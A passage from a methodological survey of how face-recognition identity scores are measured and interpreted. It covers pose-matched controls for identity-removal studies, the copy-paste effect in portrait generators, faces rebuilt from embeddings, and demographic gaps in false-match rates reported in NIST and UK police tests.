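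The two tests use different faces, and both include strangers chosen to look alike, so the change of photograph may not explain the whole difference. Even so, participants in the Kent test got a third of the same-person pairs wrong, although nobody had tried to hide anyone's identity.

In *Twin identification over viewpoint change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2022) gave people and a neural network the same pairs of faces. Like ArcFace, the network produced embeddings and compared them by their cosine. The 87 participants were students, 29 for each viewpoint. They rated how sure they were that two pictures, cropped to the inner face, showed the same person. The figures below give the chance that a participant rated a random same-person pair above a random different-person pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

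| Views compared | Unrelated people | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal and frontal | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Frontal and 45° | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Frontal and 90° | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The network's accuracy also fell at larger angles and with twins, but in five of the six conditions it did at least as well as every participant. A machine can therefore match photographs of a turned head that most strangers cannot, and strangers' failure to recognise an edited face doesn't show that a face-recognition system would fail too.

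Telling twins apart is easier in such a test than in practice, because the measure needs no threshold. A threshold that separates strangers can easily accept a twin. Schulz and colleagues found that ArcFace, AdaFace and two commercial recognisers each produced 24 false matches on frontal photographs. In the commercial recogniser they examined closely, all 24 were pairs of twins.

Parde and colleagues also checked whether the pairs that people found alike were the ones the network scored as similar. People's judgements and the network's scores correlated moderately (0.38 to 0.63) in six of nine groups of pairs. The three groups without a significant correlation included same-person pairs with a 90-degree turn. Each group had only 40 pairs, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, a low score for a profile view is poor evidence that a person would find that picture hard to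 match.

### A matched control for identity removal

An example with assumed numbers shows how much turning the head can affect the score. Suppose a person's unedited photographs average 0.68 against a set of reference photographs when taken from the front, and 0.30 when taken at a large angle. In both cases the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12. Strangers average 0.01. A removal tool then produces a picture that scores 0.25.

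If an edited picture scores 0.25 and is frontal, the edit has clearly changed something the recogniser uses, since only about one unedited frontal photograph in 6,000 would score that low. If the edit also turned the head, the same score is weak evidence that the likeness was removed, because about a third of unedited photographs at that angle would score 0.25 or less. It may even suggest that the likeness survived, since few pairs of strangers score that high.

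The remedy is to score unedited photographs under the same conditions. For each edited picture, researchers can choose an unedited photograph of the same person with similar pose, lighting, sharpness and compression, then compare both with the same references. Software that estimates head angles can check the match, and it should check up-and-down tilt as well as yaw. Photographs of other people under those conditions show what score to expect from strangers. The result can then be given as the share of the possible drop that the edit achieved:

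$$r=\frac{s_{\text{control}}-s_{\text{edited}}}{s_{\text{control}}-s_{\text{stranger}}}$$

With the frontal photographs as the control, r is (0.68 − 0.25) / (0.68 − 0.01), or 64%. With the turned photographs, it is (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.01), or 17%. Both calculations use the same edited picture, and nearly all the apparent success in the first comes from the pose. The percentage describes only the recogniser's scores, so 17% doesn't mean that 17% of people would fail to recognise the face.

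Comparisons between strangers need matched photographs too. Tian and colleagues recovered 28 to 38% of the lost gap between same-person and different-person scores by adding sunglasses to the reference pictures as well. But the different-person scores also shifted considerably, probably because two strangers in dark glasses look more alike. A threshold set on ordinary photographs might then allow more false matches than intended.

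Using several reference photographs makes the comparison less variable. If the choice of reference adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging over 24 references, the number used in *MYSTIQUE*, reduces that standard deviation to about 0.02. Averaging over references does not remove the effect of peculiarities in the edited picture itself, so a study also needs several edited pictures and several controls for each person.

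An average score can hide the reference photograph most likely to identify the person. An edited face turned to the left might score 0.10 against frontal photographs but 0.45 against one taken from the left, and someone searching for that person may well have a photograph from the left. Reporting the highest score alongside the average would reveal this, provided the highest scores for controls and strangers are taken from the same number of references.

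Using software to turn the edited face back to the front adds another edit. When Mesec and Jović did this to the test photographs with a published method, their recogniser's accuracy on CFP-FP fell from 97.9% to 85.2%. If no suitable photograph exists, a better substitute is an image made by the same generator or editing tool, with the same pose and lighting but without the removal step.

Human studies also need a control with unedited photographs of the same person. Participants in the Kent test failed to match about a third of such pairs, so if strangers failed to match 40% of edited pictures with the original person, most of those failures might have occurred without the editing. SUGAR's human study had a partial control of this kind, because participants also had to match the people whom the generator was supposed to keep.

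## Generated portraits of real people

Developers of image generators that draw a particular person want a high identity score, and report it as evidence that the portrait still depicts that person. In identity removal, the goal is a low score. The risks also differ, since a portrait can score high by copying the pose and lighting of the reference photograph, or score low despite being a good likeness because it is a drawing.

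### Scores and people's ratings

*F-Bench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) collected human ratings of 12,255 face images from 29 models. The 180 annotators gave about 491,000 ratings, which the researchers averaged into 32,742 mean opinion scores. Of these scores, 8,223 measure identity fidelity, which annotators rated separately from image quality and from how well the image matched its text prompt.

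Fourteen of the models draw faces from text alone, so there is no real person to compare with. The identity ratings cover two other tasks, customisation and restoration. In customisation, six models each drew 35 people in 20 new situations, such as playing the guitar, from one reference photograph per person. In restoration, nine models repaired poor photographs. The researchers made half of the poor photographs by degrading good ones, so annotators could compare the repair with the original. For the other half, annotators had only the poor photograph for comparison.

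The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the identity ratings. The correlation is 1 when the pictures fall in the same order by the measure as by the ratings, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. DSL-FIQA is a network that scores the quality of a face picture without comparing it with a reference.

| Task | ArcFace | DSL-FIQA | Best network trained on the ratings |
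|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Restoration, artificially degraded | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Restoration, real poor photographs | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

ArcFace scores matched people's ratings better than any other measure not trained on those ratings, but the agreement was only moderate. Liu and colleagues also report a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.34 for customisation. Ignoring ties, this means that ArcFace and the annotators put about 67% of all pairs of pictures in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing.

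On real low-quality photographs, DSL-FIQA did almost as well as ArcFace. Annotators had only a blurred picture to compare with, so they may have accepted any clean, plausible face as the right one. The networks trained on the ratings also achieve high correlations, although they normally receive only the picture they are grading. This suggests that people's identity ratings partly depend on image quality or other features visible without the reference.

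The correlation may understate how well ArcFace separates clear successes from clear failures. The identity ratings for customisation formed two groups, as if annotators had mostly decided whether the picture showed the same person or not. A measure could sort pictures into those groups quite well and still rank the pictures within each group differently from people. Liu and colleagues recruited annotators with normal eyesight but didn't look for people who knew the subjects, so the ratings mostly reflect how strangers compare two pictures.

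### The copy-paste effect

A generator can get a high score by copying the face in the reference photograph, with the same expression, angle and lighting. A generator that instead draws the person laughing in profile scores lower, even though real photographs of one person also vary in these ways.

A generator can learn during training to copy the reference face unchanged. Developers often crop that face from the same picture the generator is learning to reconstruct, so copying it is the easiest way to reduce the training loss.

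Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto*, measured the effect by scoring each output against both the reference photograph that the generator received and the target, a different real picture of the same person. The table shows six of the 16 generators in the test with one person per picture.

| Picture | Score with reference | Score with target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
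| UMO | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| PuLID | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| AnyPhoto | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-Image | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| WithAnyone | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| The real target picture | 0.52 | 1.00 | – |

InstantID scores much higher than WithAnyone when portraits are compared with the reference photograph, but their scores against the target photograph differ by only 0.004. The target, a real photograph of the same person, scores 0.52 against the reference, and 12 of the 16 generators score higher. A generated portrait can't resemble the person more than the person's own photograph does, so part of those 12 generators' scores must come from details specific to the reference photograph.

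The target score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reference is also a real photograph of the person. A perfect copy of the reference would score 0.52 with the target, more than any of the 16 generators achieved.

Yuan's tests of AnyPhoto's components show the same thing on pictures of three or four people. The version with the most obvious pasted faces had the highest scores, 0.84 with the reference and 0.49 with the target. Yuan then replaced some reference faces in training with other photographs of the same people, and blurred or recoloured the references. This stopped the copying, but the scores fell to 0.28 and 0.22. Adding an identity loss computed with ArcFace raised them to 0.59 and 0.42.

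The finished AnyPhoto therefore scores lower against both the target and the reference picture than the version that pasted faces. The difference between the two scores is more informative, and it fell from 0.34 to 0.16. Yuan also reports a copy-paste measure, which is about −1 for the target picture itself and 1 for the reference. This measure fell from 0.52 to 0.19. A high target score is good evidence of likeness only if the reference score is not much higher.

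### Training and grading with the same network

Many portrait generators use a recogniser during training. A typical example is the method in *Face Inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (Santos, Santiago and Marques, 2026), which fills in covered parts of a face. A fixed ArcFace network turns a photograph of the person into an embedding, which guides the generator. The same network then embeds the finished picture, and an identity loss penalises any difference between the two embeddings.

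Training calculates how each pixel affects the ArcFace score and adjusts the generator to reduce this loss. Some of these adjustments will make the face look more like the person, but any change that raises the score reduces the loss, even if people can't see it. Small pixel changes lowered the scores of the TIP-IM images without hiding the faces from people, and similar changes could raise a score without improving the likeness.

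The loss may also push the generator to improve the wrong parts of the face. Santos and colleagues covered the eyes, nose or mouth in photographs and found that covering the eyes lowered the score most and covering the mouth lowered it least. Getting a person's mouth right may therefore improve the score only slightly, even if a friend would notice a wrong mouth at once. To compare their method with a rival, Santos and colleagues used a different recogniser, CosFace, trained on different photographs.

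#### A score above that of a real photograph

InSwapper, a face-swapping model released in 2022, shows how far face-recognition scores can diverge from people's judgements. It uses an ArcFace embedding of one person to put that person's face into a picture of somebody else. *MYSTIQUE* used three recognisers to compare InSwapper with 13 other methods and the paper's own, also called MYSTIQUE. In each trial, raters saw a result from MYSTIQUE beside one from another method and chose the one that looked more like the person.

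| Picture | AdaFace | ArcFace | FaceNet | Raters preferred it to MYSTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | – |
| InSwapper | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 2% |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 | – |
| DreamID-V | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 21% |
| Face-Adapter | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 27% |
| GPT-Image | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 39% |

InSwapper scored higher than a real photograph with both ArcFace and AdaFace, but raters chose its picture in only 2% of trials, partly because it kept most of the jawline of the person whose face it replaced. GPT-Image scored far lower than MYSTIQUE, but raters preferred it in 63% of trials. Across all 14 compared methods, the ranking by ArcFace score correlates at about −0.3 with the ranking by raters' choices. With so few methods, that could be chance, but it doesn't support ranking them by score.

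Raters' answers about likeness and realism matched in 87% of trials, so some raters may have picked the better photograph instead of the better likeness. Raters found MYSTIQUE's pictures more realistic in 98% of trials against InSwapper, which generates faces only 128 pixels wide. GPT-Image looked more realistic than MYSTIQUE in 179 of 211 trials. In the other 32, raters chose MYSTIQUE as the better likeness about 28 times. GPT-Image's lead in likeness is therefore weak evidence that it captured the person more accurately.

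*MYSTIQUE* also includes a check that doesn't depend on raters. The researchers asked an image generator to turn each photograph into a new person of a different sex and age, with the same pose and expression. They also used InSwapper to give each photograph another person's face. ArcFace scores with the original photograph averaged 0.39 for the generated people and 0.03 for InSwapper's faces. But InSwapper moved the jawline less, by 0.09 compared with 0.14 (in units of half the distance between the eyes). The generated people may have kept some facial features that ArcFace uses, but a score of 0.39 for someone of another sex and age is hard to read as a strong likeness. InSwapper's faces scored only 0.03 even though they kept part of the original's shape.

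#### Do the gains shrink under another recogniser?

If InSwapper's advantage depends partly on ArcFace, it should be smaller with a recogniser unlike ArcFace. InSwapper reaches 106% of a real photograph's score with ArcFace and 105% with AdaFace, but only 96% with FaceNet. This drop is unusual, because the other 13 methods all come closer to a real photograph's score with FaceNet than with ArcFace. The drop doesn't appear with AdaFace, which fits the earlier evidence that ArcFace and AdaFace are too similar to check each other well. FaceNet isn't a perfect check either, because it was trained on the photograph collection that the test people came from.

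A generated portrait can score higher than a real photograph without exploiting the recogniser. InSwapper received the average of 24 ArcFace embeddings instead of one. If one person's photographs score 0.68 with one another, a picture whose embedding exactly matched the average of 24 would score about 0.82 with a new photograph. Given only one photograph, InSwapper scored 0.61 on ArcFace, below the real photograph's 0.68.

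Averaging raised InSwapper's score by 0.11 with ArcFace but only 0.07 with FaceNet, so some of the gain did not carry over to FaceNet. This comparison is rough because the two recognisers' scales differ.

Using a recogniser in training doesn't necessarily inflate that recogniser's scores by much. MYSTIQUE used an identity loss from AdaFace in its first training stage, but its pictures reached 87% of a real photograph's score with AdaFace, compared with 89% with ArcFace and 88% with FaceNet. The loss had a small weight and applied only to that stage, so a method that relies on it more heavily could behave differently.

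### Reference points for the score

An ArcFace score of 0.60 is hard to interpret without knowing what real photographs of the same people score. *MYSTIQUE* gave each method up to 24 photographs of a person and kept 24 others for grading. It excluded grading photographs that were nearly identical to the supplied ones, so copying a supplied photograph would help less. MYSTIQUE's 0.60 is 89% of the way from the average for strangers (0.01) to the average for real photographs (0.68), both given earlier.

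That percentage describes only the recogniser's scale, as InSwapper's 106% shows. It is still easier to interpret than the raw score, because the reference points account for the recogniser and the difficulty of the photographs. They also show when the score stops being informative, since an increase beyond the score of a real photograph does not indicate a better likeness.

Scores also depend on how a study combines several photographs. *MYSTIQUE* scores a picture against each photograph and averages the scores, while Ren and colleagues average the photographs' embeddings and score the picture against that average. If 24 photographs score 0.68 with one another, a picture that scores 0.60 by the first method would score about 0.72 by the second. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when both use ArcFace.

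#### Match rates

An average score can hide outputs that fail completely. Suppose one generator scores 0.60 on every picture, while another scores 0.85 on half its pictures and 0.35 on the rest. Both average 0.60, but at a threshold of 0.5, all of the first generator's pictures match and only half of the second's do. At 0.7, none of the first generator's pictures match, while half of the second's still do.

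Ren and colleagues report the share of pictures that match over a range of thresholds, which avoids choosing one threshold that happens to suit a particular method. The methods they tested had similar match rates at low thresholds and differed most above 0.6, where their company's own product kept the most matches. The results do not show at what threshold people stop recognising the person, so a difference that appears only at high thresholds may or may not affect human recognition. A curve for real photographs of the same people would show how high a match rate is reasonable to expect.

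Some of the low scores came from pictures with small faces or repeated edits. GPT-Image-2 averaged about 0.71 when the face was large, but 0.56 when it took up less than a tenth of the picture's height. Some of that drop may come from the recogniser having fewer pixels to work with. Repeated editing lowered the score from about 0.71 at the start to 0.53 after four edits. This drop is more likely to reflect a changing face, although the edits also altered things like pose and lighting.

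The company's product also came first in a preference study, in which the ten subjects and their acquaintances made about 1,000 comparisons. But each judgement combined likeness, image quality and how well the picture matched the instructions, so the result doesn't show how closely the identity score tracks likeness alone.

### Faces rebuilt from embeddings

A generated portrait can show the right age, sex and hair and still get a face-recognition score typical of a stranger. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) found this in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, when they turned stored embeddings back into faces. They fitted a linear map, a single table of weights, from a recogniser's embeddings to those of the general-purpose network CLIP. Two existing image generators that accept CLIP embeddings then drew the faces. Neither the recogniser nor the generators needed further training.

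The researchers fitted the map on photographs of 350 people and tested it on 150 others. The table compares the resulting pictures with the original photographs. They used another network to check whether seven attributes matched, including sex, age group, glasses, beard and hair shade. The ranges cover four source recognisers and both generators.

| Compared with the original photograph | ArcFace | AdaFace | Attributes that match |
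|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, same person | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Real photograph, another person | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |
| Picture from the photograph's own CLIP embedding | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 83 to 87% |
| Picture rebuilt from a recogniser's embedding | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 77 to 83% |
| Picture made with random weights | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 60 to 63% |

The rebuilt faces scored no higher on ArcFace similarity to the original than a real photograph of a stranger did. They scored slightly higher than the pictures made with random weights, which are a fairer comparison because they came from the same generators. Most of the loss of likeness seems to happen in the generators, since even pictures made from the photograph's own CLIP embedding scored only 0.10 to 0.17.

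The embeddings kept much more information about the person than these scores suggest. Rubab and colleagues used the same kind of map to match embeddings to a list of 500 celebrity names. The right name came first for 17% of ArcFace embeddings and 63% of those from one version of AdaFace, compared with 0.2% for guessing. A low score for a rebuilt face therefore doesn't show that the stored embedding is anonymous.

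The study also tested Arc2Face, which scored 0.24 with ArcFace, although its developers had reported 0.74 on invented faces. Such a large gap probably reflects differences in cropping or ArcFace version as well as in the faces. The score of 0.08 for two strangers is rather high, which would fit with looser cropping.

The rebuilt faces provide another small test of grading with the same network. Each recogniser gave higher scores to faces rebuilt from its own embeddings, but the differences were 0.02 or less. With one generator, ArcFace gave 0.056 to faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings and 0.045 to those rebuilt from AdaFace embeddings, while AdaFace gave them 0.079 and 0.098 respectively. The other generator showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

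Rubab and colleagues say the results recover a person's appearance but not fine details of identity. Their evidence for appearance comes from other networks, so it doesn't show whether a friend would recognise the faces. A friend shown a picture with the correct age, hair and beard might at least consider the right person, but a face-recognition check at a normal threshold would reject nearly all of these pictures.

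### Stylised and drawn portraits

People can recognise a politician from a few exaggerated lines in a newspaper cartoon. But face-recognition models are trained on photographs, and a drawing lacks much of the skin texture and shading that photographs contain. A drawn portrait may therefore score low because the likeness is poor, or only because it is a drawing.

A generator can get a higher identity score by copying a reference face, even when this means ignoring the prompt. In one of Yuan's examples, the prompt asked for line art. A version of AnyPhoto that copied its reference faces left a photographic face in the middle of the drawing, while the finished AnyPhoto drew the face in the requested style. Yet the copying version had much higher identity scores on the main test.

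Lower face scores for drawings can distort an average over mixed pictures. Suppose a fifth of the requests are for drawings, and a generator scores 0.30 on those and 0.70 on photographs. Its average is 0.62. A generator that returned a photograph every time would score higher, at 0.70, even if the first generator's drawings were excellent likenesses. The benchmark by Ren and colleagues includes paintings, sketches and illustrations, and they acknowledge that face scores are less suitable for stylised pictures. Reporting drawings and photographs separately would avoid the problem.

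F-Bench can't show how people would rate drawn or painted portraits, because Liu and colleagues instructed the generators to avoid paintings, sketches and cartoons. Few studies seem to have directly compared people with modern face-recognition models on the same drawn portraits. In a useful comparison, people who know the subjects would name the person in each drawing, and a model would score the same drawings against photographs of the subjects.

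Such a test would also need its own reference points. Researchers could convert real photographs of the subject and of other people into the same style, then score them against ordinary photographs of the subject. If the subject's converted photographs averaged 0.30 and those of strangers 0.05, a generated drawing at 0.28 would be a good result for that style, even though the same score would look like a failure on the scale for photographs. But converted photographs keep the proportions of the real face, so they would be a poor guide to caricatures, in which the artist changes those proportions on purpose.

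## Differences between demographic groups

An identity score that is common between strangers in one demographic group can be unusual in another. Earlier sections compared the scores of edited faces with an average score for strangers, such as the 0.01 that *MYSTIQUE* gives for ArcFace. That average can include pairs as different as an old man and a young woman. A replacement face may resemble the original much more than such pairs resemble each other, since methods such as SUGAR can keep a person's skin colour and hair.

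Tests on real photographs compare error rates between demographic groups for very large numbers of people, but the groups may also differ in how they were photographed. An experiment with generated faces can hold the photography constant, but its results depend on the generator and on the people who judge the faces.

### NIST's tests on real photographs

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) studied demographic effects using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Only the police mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, the study used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

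Grother (2026) summarises NIST's 2019 findings in the talk *Face Recognition*. False match rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, but the gaps varied greatly between algorithms.

Industry groups read the results more favourably. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* accepts that some algorithms had false match rates up to 100 times higher for people born in East Africa, but argues that such ratios look alarming even when both rates are tiny. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, from a US think tank, points to 17 leading algorithms that failed to match at most 0.49% of same-person pairs for Black women and 0.85% for white men. Those are false non-match rates, so they don't bear on the finding about false matches.

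NIST has continued the tests. Its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, describes a false match test that compares good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. There are 50 groups, made up of two sexes, five age groups and five regions. Each algorithm uses one threshold for all groups, which gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall.

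For one algorithm from 2023, Grother reports a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is more than 200 times the first and over 400 times the overall rate. These are extreme groups for a single algorithm, but Grother says that most algorithms in the continuing tests show some demographic dependence. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in September 2026, although the leading algorithms had changed.

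False non-matches follow a different pattern. Grother reports a search of 1.6 million border photographs in which one commercial algorithm had to match people across a ten-year gap between photographs. It missed 15.5% of the girls enrolled as young teenagers and 22.3% of the boys. Accuracy was best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and outside the teenage years men were easier to recognise than women. A teenager's face changes a lot in ten years, so growth probably explains much of the difference between teenagers and adults.

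### A test of the British police system

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people.

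The test measured searches, so its rates are not comparable with NIST's rates for single pairs. A false positive here means that a search for someone who was not in the gallery returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| Group | False positives, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |
| Black men | 0.4% | – |
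| Black women | 9.9% | – |
| Age 12 to 20 | 3.3% | – |
| Age 21 to 29 | 5.2% | – |
| Age 30 to 41 | 2.2% | – |
| Age 42 to 76 | 0.1% | – |

The rate for Black people is nearly 140 times the rate for White people, but I wouldn't rely on that ratio. If the searches were spread evenly over the volunteers, about 1,600 were for White people, and a rate of 0.04% would mean less than one error. One more error would have changed the ratio greatly. The gap between Black women and Black men is more reliable because it is based on dozens of errors.

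The low rate for older people seems to conflict with NIST's finding that they have more false matches. Three-quarters of the people in the gallery were 40 or younger when photographed, which may explain the low rate, because older volunteers had fewer people their own age to be confused with.

The National Physical Laboratory then ran the same pictures through a newer algorithm that the Home Office plans to use (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office*, 2025). The algorithm made no errors for any group over a wide range of thresholds, but its accuracy differed between groups outside that range. At a very strict threshold, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. At a loose one, the false positive rate ranged from 2.8% for the oldest group to 8.2% for people in their twenties, but the laboratory reported no significant difference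 by ethnicity.

Zero errors is a good result, but the test was small. It included 60 Black women, who account for perhaps 600 searches. If the true false positive rate were 0.3%, about one in six tests of that size would produce no errors. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, and for many algorithms false positives increase with gallery size.

### Why people in the same group score closer together

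Recognisers learn features that help to tell people apart, and some of those features go with sex, age and ancestry. Two women of 70 from the same region therefore share part of their embeddings. Suppose an embedding of length one consists of a part g that is common to the group and a part p that is particular to the person, both of length one and at right angles:

$$x=\sqrt{q}\,g+\sqrt{1-q}\,p$$

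For two strangers in the group, with individual parts p and p′, the identity score is

$$s=q+(1-q)\,(p\cdot p')$$

If the individual parts are unrelated, the second term averages zero and the score averages q. In a group with q = 0.12, scores between strangers then average 0.12, even if the recogniser never mistakes one person for another.

Grother includes a chart of false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries. Two men born in Ghana match falsely about once in 1,550 comparisons. The rate falls to about one in 4,600 for Ghana and Haiti, one in 8,500 for Ghana and Kenya, and one in a million for Ghana and Poland, the lowest value on the chart. The rates decline gradually with distance in ancestry, so there is no sharp boundary between groups.

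Demographic differences also affect how researchers set thresholds. If a test collection has six equally large groups, one random pair in six comes from the same group. If those pairs produce nearly all the false matches, a threshold with an overall false match rate of 0.1% has a rate of about 0.6% within groups. The within-group rate is the relevant one for an identity-removal study that replaces faces with others of the same sex and race.

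#### Why false match rates differ more

A threshold usually lies far out in the tail of the different-person scores, where a small shift in the scores has a large effect on the false match rate. For example, suppose that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, and that the threshold is 0.30. If strangers average 0.05 in one group and 0.12 in another, the false match rate is about 1 in 5,600 in the first group and 1 in 200 in the second, which is 28 times as high.

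The same shift has a smaller effect on the false non-match rate. If same-person pairs average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.12, about 0.18% fall below the threshold. Lowering the average to 0.58 raises this to 1.0%, between five and six times as many. The shared part of the embedding wouldn't lower the same-person average anyway, because two photographs of one person also share it.

NIST gives different causes for false matches and false non-matches. False matches occur even between excellent portraits, when an algorithm gives one group higher scores than another, which can happen if the training photographs include too few people from that group. False non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Better photography can reduce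 false non-matches without changing the algorithm.

The British results only partly fit this. Asian people had more false positives than White people and were also found more often, as expected if all their scores were slightly higher. Black people had more false positives but were found less often, so a simple shift in scores can't explain both errors.

### An experiment with generated faces

Photographs of different groups may also differ in lighting, age, hairstyle or camera. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, avoided these differences by generating faces and changing one attribute at a time. They used EG3D, the generator in most of the GUIDE experiments.

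They began with 1,000 random faces and kept 100 that were realistic and varied. From each, they made six versions: a man and a woman who looked White, Black or East Asian. The other features were meant to stay roughly the same. Each of the 600 resulting faces then received the same set of changes:

- the head turned 15 or 30 degrees to either side
- light from above, below, the left or the right
- four changes of expression, from frowning to smiling
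- four changes of age

The researchers had 17 pictures of each of 600 faces, or 10,200 in all. They removed everything except the head, then formed 12,000 pairs intended to show the same person and 36,000 intended to show two different people of the same race and sex.

A generated face belongs to no real person, so there is no true answer to whether two pictures show the same person, and the researchers relied on human judges instead. Nine annotators looked at each pair and chose one of five answers, from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (same) to 1 (different), dropped the two highest and two lowest, and averaged the other five. They counted pairs at 0.3 or below as the same person, and other cut-offs gave similar results. In total, 1,905 people made 432,000 judgements of 48,000 pairs. Annotators also made 123,000 judgements of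 single pictures to check age, expression, skin colour, sex and realism.

#### What the recognisers got wrong

Liang and colleagues tested three recognisers. Two were ResNet-34 networks trained with ArcFace, one on MS1MV3 and the other on Glint360K. These networks are smaller than the 100-layer ones in most of the earlier comparisons. The third recogniser was trained on the VGGFace2 dataset with SphereFace, an older margin loss. All three made the fewest errors on White men and women, but the other differences between groups depended on which attribute changed.

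| Attribute changed | Main differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | all three differed clearly by race; ArcFace on Glint360K did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | fairly even; ArcFace on MS1MV3 did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | all three did best on White men |
| Age | all three did worst on Black men; SphereFace was clearly better on White faces |

Differences between men and women were less consistent than those between races. The recognisers performed worst on Black women under some changes and on Black men under another, which is a reason not to treat "women" or "Black people" as one group.

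Turning the head lowered the score, even at 30 degrees or less. Earlier evidence on pose came from comparing separate photographs. Here only the angle was supposed to change, so the drop is easier to attribute to the angle. Pose and expression affected the recognisers more than lighting and age did. Two strangers of the same race and sex also scored higher than strangers who differed in these, which agrees with NIST's results on real portraits.

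#### What the design can and cannot rule out

The main advantage is that every group gets the same changes. If a recogniser does worse on Black women than on White men when both turn 30 degrees, the reason can't be a worse angle or a cheaper camera in the women's photographs. Researchers can try to match such conditions in ordinary photographs, but some differences always remain.

Unusually, the experiment counts a pair as a false match when the recogniser accepts it but most annotators see two people. It therefore directly tests how well the scores agree with strangers' judgements. Scores and judgements agreed less well for Black and East Asian faces, so a raw score is a poorer guide to what strangers would see in those groups.

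A biased generator could produce some of this by itself. If EG3D learned from fewer Black faces, it might draw them with less variety. Two supposedly different Black women would then look more alike than two real women usually do. The annotators would label the closest pairs as the same person, but pairs just beyond the cut-off would remain, with high identity scores. The recogniser would then appear to make more false matches because of the generator. The relighting software could also work less well on dark skin, in which case the groups did not receive the same change. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can add artefacts or change features they meant to leave alone. They removed the least realistic pictures, which left 11,682 same-person and 35,406 different-person pairs.

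Annotator bias could also create or hide a gap between groups. People tend to be worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own, and the researchers could not ensure that annotators came from different regions. If most annotators had trouble with East Asian faces, they might label two different people as the same person. The study would then count a false non-match when a recogniser correctly separated those people, and a correct match when it confused them too.

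Liang and colleagues found no significant differences in the annotators' answers between groups, which is somewhat reassuring. They also describe the annotators as consistent, but the typical standard deviation for a pair was about 0.3, more than the 0.25 step between neighbouring answers. Averaging reduces this noise, but many pairs near the cut-off could easily have fallen on the other side of it. Hair might also have influenced the judgements, since pictures made from one starting face often had nearly the same hairstyle, but the results were similar when the researchers removed the hair.

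### One threshold, two levels of protection

A simple calculation shows what these gaps do to an anonymisation test. Suppose a recogniser uses one threshold for everyone, and its false match rate within the group is 0.2% in group A and 3% in group B. An anonymiser takes 1,000 photographs of people in each group and replaces every face with a random face from the same group. The expected numbers still declared to show the original person are

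$$1000\times0.002=2\qquad\text{and}\qquad1000\times0.03=30$$

The success rates are 99.8% for group A and 97.0% for group B. At least against this recogniser, the method does not protect both groups equally, since its failure rate is 15 times as high for group B. A paper that combined the groups would report 98.4%, and readers would not know that nearly all the failures came from group B.

The gap grows when people have several photographs. If the anonymiser draws a new random face for each of 20 photographs, the chance of at least one match is about 4% for a person in group A and 46% for a person in group B.

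However, the anonymiser treated the groups identically, and all 2,000 pictures now show somebody else. A friend would have no more reason to recognise the 30 matched faces in group B than the other 970. If the score is meant to measure whether people can recognise someone, the 30 matches are measurement errors, and the test understates how well group B is protected. If it is meant to measure whether an automated system can identify someone, the matches are real failures. The comparison means little unless a paper states which of these it is measuring.

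A small test would probably miss the difference. With 50 people per group, the expected number of matches would be 0.1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, and about one test in five would produce no matches in either group.

An anonymiser could also improve its privacy score by making people look as if they belong to a different demographic group. According to Grother's figures, making every Ghanaian man look Polish would almost eliminate matches. It would also hide the men's ancestry, which few users of the pictures would want. Privacy scores are therefore only comparable between methods that keep the same attributes.

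### Thresholds for each group

The most direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold, set to produce the same false match rate. In the bell-curve example, raising the second group's threshold from 0.30 to 0.37 would equalise the rates. But if same-person scores have the same distribution in both groups, this would raise the second group's false non-match rate from 0.18% to 1.0%.

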